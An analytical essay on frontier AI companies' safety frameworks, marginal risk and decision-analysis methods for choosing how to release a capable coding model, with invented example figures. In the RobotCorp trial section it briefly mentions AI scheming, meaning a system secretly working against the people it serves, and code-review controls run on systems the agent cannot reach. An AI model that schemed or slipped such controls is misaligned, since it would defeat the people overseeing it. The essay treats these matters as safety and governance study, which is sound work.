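The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have joined the company because they believed it would stop if it could not make its models safe. Thezvi expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but describes the policy's fundamental principle as flexibility.

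Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objects that the company gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy. He considers the framework weaker and says it places no binding limits on how the company uses models internally.

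Amodei replied with his own list, which includes Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its very aggressive filtering of biology questions, its delay of a model called Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost to Anthropic, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for safety. But it doesn't address Calvin's point about commitments, because people outside the company want to know what it will do next time, perhaps under different leaders.

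On balance, GovAI sides with Anthropic. Its researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though they add that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react. The constraints are real. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so it would find it very hard to hold back new models for half a year while its rivals released theirs.

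Still, Anthropic's argument supports a narrower change than the one it made. If the danger is that a lone pause would give the lead to careless rivals, the company could have kept its limit and written an exception for that case. It had time to do so, since the case had not arisen. The strongest part of its defence may be its view that, in place of company promises, third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic judges its own safety arguments until a third party has that authority.

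### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework keeps a limit with an exception. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

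OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development too, because the model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

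This test does not explicitly include a model's benefits. If the risk is not sufficiently minimised, a model that could cure diseases fails just as a model that writes advertisements does. But someone has to decide what "sufficiently" means, and a person who expects great benefits may accept more remaining risk.

That decision starts with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, which reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, can approve or reject the recommendation and decides how much remaining risk to accept. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's safety specialists can formally object to a release but can't block it.

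OpenAI allows an exception if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than anything Anthropic has promised for the same situation, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

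OpenAI also limits which dangers the framework covers. Among other things, a danger must be measurable, and the harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These limits keep the framework manageable but exclude harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to supplement its Preparedness Framework. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also strengthening its monitoring and building in safeguards earlier in development. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging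 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a large amount for a company whose main expense is computing.

There was also a dispute that month over who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters because the advisory group's advice can only be as good as the evidence it receives.

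### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses thresholds, called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate, and an internal governance body must approve it before general release. Benefits are considered mainly as a reason to limit safeguards. When Google DeepMind introduced the framework in 2024, it warned that stronger security can slow innovation and make AI less widely available.

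Google DeepMind also made the collective-action argument a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what the others did. Anthropic's rewrite drew a stronger reaction, probably because Anthropic had promised more.

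In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta explicitly committed to considering a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to develop and release it. But the company would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk. If a model would significantly help with such an attack but not be enough to make it possible, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Senior managers would make the final decisions.

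The word "uniquely" means that Meta measured a model's danger against what already existed. A model that could guide someone through a chemical attack falls outside Meta's most serious category if another available tool could do the same.

### Marginal risk and the shifting baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. If $R$ is the chance of a serious attack in a given year, the marginal risk of releasing model $A$ is

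$$\Delta R_A = R(\text{other models and } A) - R(\text{other models only})$$

This measure makes sense because a company deciding whether to release a model can change only the risk that depends on its decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, withholding a second such model prevents little harm and deprives honest users of everything they would have gained from it.

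The baseline also changes quickly. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind closed ones by only about four months on average. A company that withholds a dangerous ability may therefore gain only months of safety. That time can still be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an attack.

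The objection is that companies can each add a small marginal risk while the total becomes large. In an invented example with two companies, the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year if neither releases its model, 5% if only one does, and 5.5% if both do, because the second model gives attackers little that they don't get from the first. Once both have released, each company can correctly say that, given the other's model, its own adds only half a percentage point. Together they have added 4.5 points, and neither accepts responsibility for most of that increase.

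The same thing can happen over time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each new model adds half a point to the risk and that companies treat an increase of that size as acceptable. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases the risk has risen by five points, although nobody approved an increase of more than half a point.

Supporters of marginal risk can answer that the two companies have a coordination problem that neither can solve alone. They are right, and Anthropic gave the same argument for changing its policy. But a company that accepts this argument should also want to know the total risk, because it shows how badly the companies need to coordinate.

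Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken precautions against this problem. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These commitments make it less likely that total risk will rise unnoticed, but they don't stop it from rising, since Anthropic sets no limit on it.

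OpenAI's requirement that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk comes closer to capping total risk, but repeated changes can still get around it, because several increases that are each too small to be meaningful can add up. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the careless rival, but this helps little. Three companies could each meet that requirement by being slightly more protective than the same careless one, which would still set the standard for all of them.

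A fixed baseline avoids the drift. Anthropic uses one to define its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, comparing a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model that does the work of a rare specialist crosses that threshold no matter how many competitors' models can do the same. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year, and less useful for predicting what would happen if the company withheld the model. A company could report results against both a fixed and a current baseline, using the first to show how much the danger has grown and the second to show how much of it depends on the next release.

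### How the policies score against other industries' standards

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compared twelve of these policies with established practice in safety-critical industries, scoring each against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

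The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice on each criterion from any of the twelve policies. So a company could do much better by copying its competitors, but it would still lack about half of what the researchers looked for.

Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, said at what level of ability they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. Without a stated tolerance, a company has wide discretion. OpenAI has to minimise risk "sufficiently", and Anthropic has to make a "strong" argument under its conditional promises. Honest people could disagree on the same evidence about whether either company had done so, so a critic who suspects a company of breaking its own rules will often be unable to prove it.

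The scores are for written policies, and a company may act better or worse than its policy. They also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy, which would probably score higher on some criteria and lower on others. Its Risk Reports and outside reviews strengthen governance, but it is vaguer about when the company would stop. A low score also partly reflects the view that AI companies should manage risk as older industries do. Engineers in those industries can often use decades of accident records to set numerical limits. An AI company that published a tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years would still have to show that its risk estimate was meaningful.

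## How should the objectives be set?

People want a capability threshold in order to prevent some harm, but a company can stay below the threshold and still cause that harm, for example by giving everyone a moderately capable model without a filter. This is one reason to set objectives before options, as in the PrOACT procedure. Ralph Keeney, who helped create it, calls this approach value-focused thinking, after his 1992 book of that title.

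His method separates fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which the person wants because they lead to something else. Fundamental objectives are for judging options, and means objectives are useful for thinking of new ones. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of someone who studies only to get a pay rise, for whom knowledge is a means. Someone who enjoys knowing things wants knowledge for its own sake. Whether an objective is fundamental or a means therefore depends on who holds it.

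Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, explain how a group can set its objectives. Each stakeholder first writes a list alone, because hearing other people's ideas may draw them away from their own. An analyst then asks each stakeholder why each item on their list is important. The organisation responsible for the decision merges the lists, removes duplicates, puts similar concerns into common terms, and shows each stakeholder where their concerns appear in the merged list. A concern that only one person raised stays on the list. Nobody assigns weights yet, because an objective's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, and there are no options yet.

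### Means and ends in a model release

In an invented case, the release example, a company has trained a model that is very good at writing software and finding flaws in it, and must decide how to release it. The company asks for lists of objectives from its head of safety, its head of sales, a programmer who would use the model, and the manager of a hospital's computer network. The head of safety's list begins with "stay below the capability threshold", and the head of sales's list begins with "ship before our rival".

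The analyst asks the head of safety why the threshold matters. She answers that a model above it could find flaws in well-protected systems. Criminals could use the model to break into places like the hospital, and patients could die. She gives no further reason because she values patients' lives for their own sake. Her fundamental objective is to avoid serious harm to people outside the company.

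Staying below the threshold is a rather loose means to that end. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk and often don't account for outside circumstances, such as what attackers are doing. A model just above the threshold but available only to forty vetted security teams might do less harm than one just below it that anyone can use. If the head of safety also thought that a company should keep its published promises whatever the consequences, staying below the threshold would be part of a second fundamental objective, but here we assume that she doesn't.

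The head of sales wants to be first because that would bring in customers, and so income, which the shareholders want. It would also give programmers a useful tool sooner. He also believes that his company is more careful than its rival, and that if it sets the standard for such products, criminals will get less help from all of them. The head of safety's threshold is also meant to reduce the help criminals get.

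The two therefore disagree partly about a question of fact, whether launching first would make the rival's product safer. They could look for evidence, such as whether competitors copied the safeguards in earlier launches. Knowing the goals also suggests new options. If the company wants to set a standard, it could publish its safeguards before it releases the model.

When an analyst keeps asking why an objective matters, it is better to stop at an end that this decision can noticeably affect. Saving programmers' time and protecting patients both contribute to human welfare, but "increase human welfare" won't help anyone choose between October and December.

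*Multiple Objective Decision Making* (Wall and MacKenzie, 2015) recommends asking "What do you mean by that?" when an objective is too vague. In its example, an army commander wants a radar with high performance. He turns out to mean long range, resistance to jamming, and links to other units, and an engineer can check each of those.

In the release example, the merged list has four fundamental objectives: save users work, avoid serious harm to outsiders, keep users able to manage without the model, and earn income. The programmer contributed the third because he was afraid of forgetting how to program.

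### What people leave out

People are surprisingly bad at saying what they want when asked. In three studies, Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision about their own education or career. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already written down.

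| Decision | Students in the analysis | Objectives ticked (average) | Already on the student's own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time students choosing an MBA | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive students choosing an MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students had missed more than half of their own objectives, including important ones. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. For 35% of them, the objective they ranked first was one they had left out of their original list. The internship students were facing a real choice and had a week to think about it. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

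The students may have ticked some objectives on the master list only because they sounded plausible. But when the researchers added a bogus objective to the ratings, the internship students gave it only 2.9 out of 9, so they weren't rating everything as important.

Executives did no better at listing their objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of Seagate Software, which its parent company was assembling from about a dozen acquired firms. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and let them correct their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. On average, each had named 14 of the 39, or 36%.

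Bond and colleagues' 2010 experiments tested ways to recover the missing objectives. In the largest, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts at random. Five of the prompts began by warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Prompt | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any (%) |
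|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20.0 |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7 |
| Warning, then add any under four category headings | 3.56 | 81.4 |

The warning produced most of the improvement, and asking for a large number of objectives helped further. The category headings did not reliably help more than the warning alone. Some students may have reached their target by splitting one objective into two, but they rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

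Giving people examples was less successful. In an experiment with 158 students, some saw four sample objectives before listing their own reasons for choosing an MBA. They missed an average of 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. The researchers suspect that people fixate on the examples they see.

A company therefore combines two of the weakest methods when it publishes a draft list of its aims and asks the public whether anything is missing. It would probably do better to have people write their own lists, tell them that the lists are almost certainly incomplete, and ask them to double the length before showing them the draft. However, the evidence comes mostly from business students thinking about their own lives, and the researchers did not test whether longer lists lead to better decisions.

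### Checking the list

A good set of objectives is complete, free of double counting, concise and understandable. It should also be possible to say which results are better on one objective without knowing the results on the others.

If the list of objectives is incomplete, a bad option can look good. Without the programmer's contribution, a release that left thousands of people unable to work without the model would score no worse than one that didn't. Someone would probably notice the omission only after the decision.

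Counting the same objective twice can reverse a choice. Suppose a weaker model and a stronger model with restricted access both score 8 out of 10 for avoiding harm, while the weaker one scores 4 for saving work and the stronger one scores 7. The stronger model has the higher total, 15 to 12. If someone then adds "stay below the threshold" as an objective, and the weaker model scores 10 on it and the stronger one 2, the weaker model leads 22 to 17, even though the threshold's only purpose was to avoid harm and both options avoid it equally well.

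Dividing some objectives more finely than others can have a similar effect. Wall and MacKenzie use six measures for their radar, including three for performance and one for availability. If the commander treats all six as equally important, performance counts three times as much as availability, which he may never have intended. A company could make the same mistake if it divided harm into break-ins, fraud and blackouts but kept "save users work" as a single objective.

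The formal comparison should use a concise set of objectives because someone has to estimate how well every option does on each one. Thirty objectives and six options would require 180 estimates. Bond and colleagues imagine a decision with 30 objectives, of which 19 help people create options, 8 help them screen out poor ones, and only 5 enter the formal comparison. A company can safely drop an objective from the comparison if all the options do about equally well on it. But it could also use this step to get rid of an inconvenient concern, so it should record why it dropped each objective.

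People also need to understand the objectives the same way. If the safety team reports an "attack success rate" of 0.4%, one director might think that 0.4% of criminals will succeed, and another that 0.4% of attempts get past the filter. They might then both approve the release while believing different things about it.

The last requirement, preferential independence, is more technical. Write $(x, y)$ for an option with result $x$ on one objective and $y$ on another, and $\succsim$ for "is at least as good as". Preferences on the first objective are independent of the second if

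$$(x_1, y) \succsim (x_2, y) \text{ for one } y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (x_1, y) \succsim (x_2, y) \text{ for every } y$$

Suppose the company had listed "release early" as an objective. It would prefer October to December if its filter works, and December to October if it doesn't. A method that scores the date and the filter separately and adds the points will give the same month more points for its date whether or not the filter works, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. This kind of failure often means that the list includes a means objective. The company can replace the date with two objectives, saving more work and causing less harm, because an improvement in either is better regardless of the result on the other.

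### Choosing the measures

A performance measure is a scale for recording how well an option does on an objective. Natural measures use quantities that anyone can count or physically measure, such as income in dollars or hours of work saved. Wall and MacKenzie recommend natural measures wherever possible.

Proxy measures can also be counted, but they stand in for what matters. The radar's range is a proxy for how much warning the army would get, since nobody knows how fast the enemy's bombers will fly. Likewise, the number of dangerous requests a model answers is a proxy for harm.

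Constructed scales, which have a description for each level, are for objectives without a natural unit. For example, Wall and MacKenzie rate the mental load on a radar operator as low with fewer than three signals to attend to, medium with three or four, and high with five or more.

Users' dependence on a model also needs a constructed scale. The invented scale below assumes that people who have used the model at work for six months then go without it for two weeks.

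| Level | What happens when users go without the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | They do their usual work as quickly and as well as before they adopted it. |
| 2 | They finish all their usual work to the same standard, but more slowly than before they adopted it. |
| 3 | They make more mistakes or leave some tasks undone, but recover their old skill within the two weeks. |
| 4 | They can no longer do a central part of their job that they used to do, and would need months of retraining. |
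| 5 | They are at level 4, and nobody else in their organisation can do that part of the job either. |

According to *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), a good measure is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The dependence scale is fairly direct, because it describes what people can do. Hours of use per day would be a proxy, since someone can use a tool constantly and still manage without it. The scale is less comprehensive, because it covers only work, and a chatbot people use for company would need a different one. It is weakest on being operational, because the information is hard to get. A developer can't run a six-month trial before every launch, so it would have to rely on data from users of earlier models.

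The scale compares people with their own earlier ability. Someone who could never program without the model has not lost a skill, so a high dependence score would make her gain look like a harm.

The steps between levels need not matter equally. Wall and MacKenzie ask the decision maker to rate each improvement from 0 to 10 and then divide by the total. For their radar, going from 200 to 300 km adds about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while going from 700 to 800 km adds only about 0.01, because by then the army has enough warning. Suppose that the company rates an improvement in dependence from level 5 to level 4 at 10, from 4 to 3 at 6, from 3 to 2 at 3, and from 2 to 1 at 1. The value of level 3 is then

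$$v(3) = \frac{10 + 6}{10 + 6 + 3 + 1} = 0.8$$

Going from level 5 to level 3 is worth 0.8, and going from level 3 to level 1 is worth only 0.2. A company that averaged the level numbers would treat those two improvements as equal.

### When the objectives change

Risk management standards tend to recommend setting objectives at the start of planning, but also recommend constant revision. Ziosi and colleagues think this tension is especially strong for frontier AI. A general-purpose system can do things nobody planned for, and a breakthrough may change what the organisation is trying to achieve.

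In the release example, programmers might start asking the model about their medication. The company's list covers harm to outsiders, but not harm to users who follow bad advice. The company would need to add an objective that it might have missed even with careful planning. Ziosi and colleagues cite advice to settle on some first principles, so that an organisation doesn't have to improvise after every surprise. Fundamental objectives can partly serve this purpose, because they usually change more slowly than thresholds or test scores. For example, "avoid serious harm to outsiders" still makes sense after a breakthrough that makes last year's threshold useless.

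Adaptive management lets environmental managers act while they are still learning. As Gregory and McDaniels describe it, managers treat policies as experiments and value plans that are flexible and easy to monitor. An AI company could take a similar approach by releasing a model in stages. But institutional, political and organisational barriers have blocked many of the more innovative plans for adaptive management, and a company with impatient customers would also face barriers.

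A company can also cheat by revising its objectives. If tests show that a model makes people highly dependent, and the company then decides that dependence was never important, it has fitted its objectives to its product. It can guard against this by dating each version of the list, stating in advance what would justify a change, and judging its preferred option by both the old list and the new one.

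### Consulting people who have no power

Some researchers object that collecting everyone's values does little good if the same few people still decide. Ziosi and colleagues report that these critics describe technical methods for making AI systems balance competing views as "pluralism washing", because they think the methods fail to address systematic biases and unequal power in the industry. For example, a company could train a model to represent twenty moral outlooks fairly and still decide alone what to build and whom to sell it to.

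The same complaint applies to consulting people about a release. The hospital's network manager can get "avoid serious harm to outsiders" onto the list of objectives, but the company's executives still choose the measures, the weights and the option.

Consulting stakeholders can be useful even if they have no power over the decision. If people overlook half of their own objectives, executives will surely overlook many of other people's, and the network manager may tell them something they had not considered. But a consultation can also make it look as if the people affected by a decision had agreed to it. When the company shows stakeholders where it included their concerns, they can check that it recorded them, but not that it gave them any weight. A better test is whether the company can name something participants could have said that would have changed its decision.

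Gregory and McDaniels write that successful deliberation requires agreement on the ground rules. Those rules should cover how much the participants can change. If the company wants only advice, it should tell the network manager so before she agrees to take part.

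## How are options found and ruled out?

Once a company has set its objectives, it needs options to judge against them. Many arguments about a new model skip this step and start with a single proposal, "release or not". In the release example, the head of sales would take "release" to mean that every programmer gets the model in October, and the hospital's network manager would take it to mean that criminals get it too. Both might agree to a release to forty vetted security teams, but nobody has asked them. "Not releasing" is just as vague. It could mean holding the model back for three months or for good, with or without letting the company's own engineers use it.

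*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and control access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards that a skilled user can remove, or publish it with almost no safeguards. Each policy came out best under some assumptions. How often each did so depended heavily on the range of assumptions used, so a developer can't use the comparison to pick a policy. But a developer who considers only the first and last policies could easily miss the best one.

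### The RobotCorp trial

The way a decision is worded can exclude good options before anyone compares them. Keeney (2021) therefore treats the decision, the objectives and the alternatives as parts of a single frame.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants to speed up the company's programming with an AI coding agent, a system that writes software with little supervision. Four people with backgrounds ranging from safety engineering to philosophy spent 12 weeks on the case. Some played the experts who prepare the safety argument, and others played the manager who decides.

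RobotCorp wanted to make its software development more productive. Barrett and colleagues point out that it could have trained its engineers, outsourced work to a cheaper country, or bought better tools that don't use AI. Instead, RobotCorp framed the decision as whether it could safely deploy AI coding agents. Even a perfect safety argument would have shown only that an agent was safe enough, not that it was the best way to raise productivity. RobotCorp would not have found out, for example, whether training its engineers could bring half the improvement at almost no risk.

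Within that frame, the team changed its plan substantially. It first planned for general use of the agent across the company, and hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. The team found objections to the safety case that it couldn't answer, so it stopped developing that plan and brainstormed others. It limited the agent to the product development team and designed a review that all the agent's code would have to pass before going into a product. The review's checks ran on systems the agent couldn't reach.

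Eventually the team stopped asking whether to deploy and asked a smaller question, whether RobotCorp should pay for the controls and evidence that a later decision to deploy would need. This is easier to answer because RobotCorp can stop the work if it goes badly. But each round of spending gives the company another reason to want to approve deployment, and training the engineers still gets no attention.

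The trial was a role-play with little real evidence, run to test a way of documenting what decision makers understand. It illustrates how a team can find new options when its first plan fails, but it can't show that those options would work.

### From objectives to options

People also overlook options when nothing in the wording excludes them. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, participants identified fewer than half of their own options, much as Bond and colleagues' students had missed more than half of their objectives. The missed options were, on average, as good as the ones they found.

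If the missed options vary in quality as much as the ones the person considered, the best option is more likely than not one they missed. Even someone who compares a short list carefully may be choosing among poor options.

In the other four studies, Siebert and Keeney found that people thought of more and better options when they used their objectives to generate them. These were personal decisions, and a company's specialists may do better than individuals thinking about their own lives. Still, using objectives this way takes little effort, and there is no obvious reason why it would work only for personal decisions.

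A company takes each objective and asks how it could be achieved, which is the reverse of asking why it matters. Cook and colleagues develop options from the answers, which are called means objectives. Asked how to avoid serious harm to outsiders, the head of safety might suggest strong filters, while the network manager might suggest giving the model first to the people who repair hospital software. The question can also produce options that people would probably not think of if they spent the meeting arguing about October. For example, asked how to keep users able to manage without the model, the programmer might suggest a mode in which he writes the first draft and the model only corrects it.

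### A table of levers

Most of these ideas concern one feature of a release, but the developer has to choose a complete plan. Cook and colleagues recommend using a strategy table to sort possible actions into categories and then combine them into packages. For a model release, the categories could be five things the developer controls.

| Lever | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Who has access | Company staff; vetted organisations; everyone |
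| Which functions | Writing code; also finding security flaws; also writing programs that exploit them |
| Which safeguards | Light filters; strong filters; strong filters and a log of each user's requests |
| When | At once; in stages; after a delay |
| What way back | Withdraw access at any time; withdraw it after a notice period; none, because users have their own copies |

Three settings for each of five levers give $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Some make no sense. For example, a company can't reliably log requests from people who run their own copies of the model. Nobody needs to study all the rest, but the table makes it easier to notice that every proposal so far has used the same setting for one of the levers.

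The levers can also make up for one another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving organisations with a legitimate need access to the most capable systems through hosted services or formal agreements, with identity checks, logs, and the power to revoke access. A company that knows who its users are and can cut them off may need fewer restrictions on what the model does for them.

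People may have permission to use a model without being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a system's components from access to them, which also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. For example, a hospital gains little from permission to download a model if it can't afford the computers to run it.

Developers can release a system in stages instead of choosing only between now and later. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested that developers could first publish their research and the system's general design, then let people use the system online, and release the model's weights (the numbers training produces) only once they understand its safety better. A developer can withdraw an online service but can't recall weights that people have copied.

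Commey works out when giving defenders a head start is worth something. Let $T_P$ be the time the selected defenders need to put their protection in place, $T_S$ the time a capable attacker needs to get an equivalent model elsewhere, and $\tau$ the time until public release. The defenders benefit from an exclusive head start only if

$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finishing, $\mu$ for the defenders and $\lambda_S$ for the attackers. The probability that the defenders finish in time is then

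$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

In Commey's baseline, attackers need a little over a year on average ($\lambda_S = 0.95$ per year). Suppose defenders need three months on average to install repairs ($\mu = 4$ per year, an invented figure). A three-month head start then succeeds 57% of the time. Doubling the head start to six months raises the chance of success to 74%, but keeping it at three months and cutting the defenders' average to one month raises the chance to 89%. A company planning a head start should therefore ask how quickly defenders can install repairs before it debates how long the head start should be.

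Withholding a model can favour attackers. Commey points out that a restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A criminal group may be able to steal a model or buy access through a middleman, while a small hospital can't. Release isn't necessarily better, because a public model also helps less skilled criminals who couldn't otherwise get the capability. The company should consider whom each option delays as well as for how long.

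### The release example

The company in the release example develops five options from its table of levers. In all of them the model stays on the company's servers, so "open" means that anyone can sign up to use it, and the company can withdraw access. All five also offer the same functions, because the company's engineers can't yet separate the model's ability to write software from its ability to find flaws in it. The figures below are invented estimates for the first year.

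| Option | Useful tasks (millions) | Expected serious misuse incidents | Legitimate requests refused (%) | Users' dependence (1 to 5, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open release with light filters | 100 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| B. Open release with strong filters | 90 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C. Vetted users first, everyone after three months | 80 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D. Three months' delay for all, then strong filters | 68 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
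| E. Vetted users only | 30 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Income was one of the company's four objectives, but it has no column because the company charges by the task. Ranking the options by income would therefore give the same order as ranking them by useful tasks. Whoever later decides how much weight to give a million tasks will need to count the money they bring in as well as the work they save.

The company added the column for refusals after the programmer saw filters among the levers. He objected that turning away an honest person is unfair to that person, even if the total amount of work hardly changes. The company agreed to make avoiding this unfairness a separate objective. It must not count the lost work again in the new column, since the first column already includes it.

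Cook and colleagues advise always including the option of doing nothing. Here, doing nothing would mean no tasks, no incidents and no refusals, with dependence at level 1. The company leaves this option out because everyone it consulted prefers E, including the head of safety, who expects the vetted users to repair flaws that criminals could otherwise exploit.

Nobody has designed an option to reduce dependence. In the dependence column, four of the five options are at level 3, and E is better mainly because fewer kinds of people use the model. The programmer's idea of writing the first draft himself could be added to any of the five, but in the comparison that follows, we assume the company has no time to build it.

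### Dropping dominated options

Option C is better than option D on three objectives and equal on the fourth. With C, users complete 12 million more tasks, the company expects one fewer serious incident, and the model refuses 3% of legitimate requests instead of 5%. Dependence is at level 3 with both. D is therefore a dominated option, and the company can drop it, even though D looks cautious because nobody outside the company gets the model for three months.

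C lets some people use the model earlier than D does, but it can still be safer because these vetted users spend the three months finding and repairing flaws. With D, criminals and defenders both start in the fourth month. The vetted users in C also report which harmless requests the filter blocks, so the company can improve the filter before everyone else gets access.

People with opposed values can agree to drop D. Suppose each person scores an option by adding up its value $v_i$ on each objective, multiplied by a weight $w_i$ for how much that objective matters. The difference between C and D is then

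$$V(C) - V(D) = \sum_i w_i\,[v_i(C) - v_i(D)]$$

None of the terms in square brackets is negative, and three are positive. The head of sales may give nearly all the weight to tasks and the network manager nearly all of it to incidents, but as long as all the weights are positive, both will prefer C. They don't have to reveal their weights. *Making Decisions*, a set of slides on the method that Keeney developed with Hammond and Raiffa, puts removing dominated options before making any trade-offs because it leaves fewer hard comparisons.

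They do have to agree about the facts, or at least about which option does better on each objective. Suppose the head of safety worries that one of the vetted teams will leak access to criminals, which would cause another 20 incidents. If she puts the chance of a leak at more than 5%, she expects more than 3 incidents with C, and D is no longer dominated. Cook and colleagues recommend giving a margin of error for each entry in such a table. If the company's estimates are "2, give or take 2" for C and "3, give or take 2" for D, it should look more closely at leaks before it discards D.

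The list of objectives must also be complete. Cook and colleagues warn that people may resist an option that beats all the others in the table if the table omits something they care about. The programmer may still prefer D because he thinks it unfair that forty chosen organisations get a three-month start on everyone else. Equal treatment would then be another objective, and D would have to stay in the comparison because it does better than C on that objective. The company should find out why someone defends a dominated option before concluding that he hasn't understood the table.

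An option can also be so nearly dominated that people are willing to drop it. If D refused 2.9% of legitimate requests, it would beat C by a tenth of a percentage point on that objective but still do worse on tasks and incidents. Cook and colleagues call this practical dominance. Dropping D would then require a small value judgement that the tenth of a point doesn't matter.

### Ruling options out with a limit

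No option dominates A, which has the most useful tasks and the fewest refusals, but A also has 12 expected serious incidents. The company therefore adopts a screening limit, a minimum or maximum that rules an option out whatever its other merits. It sets a maximum of five expected serious incidents in an option's first year, which rules out A and leaves B, C and E.

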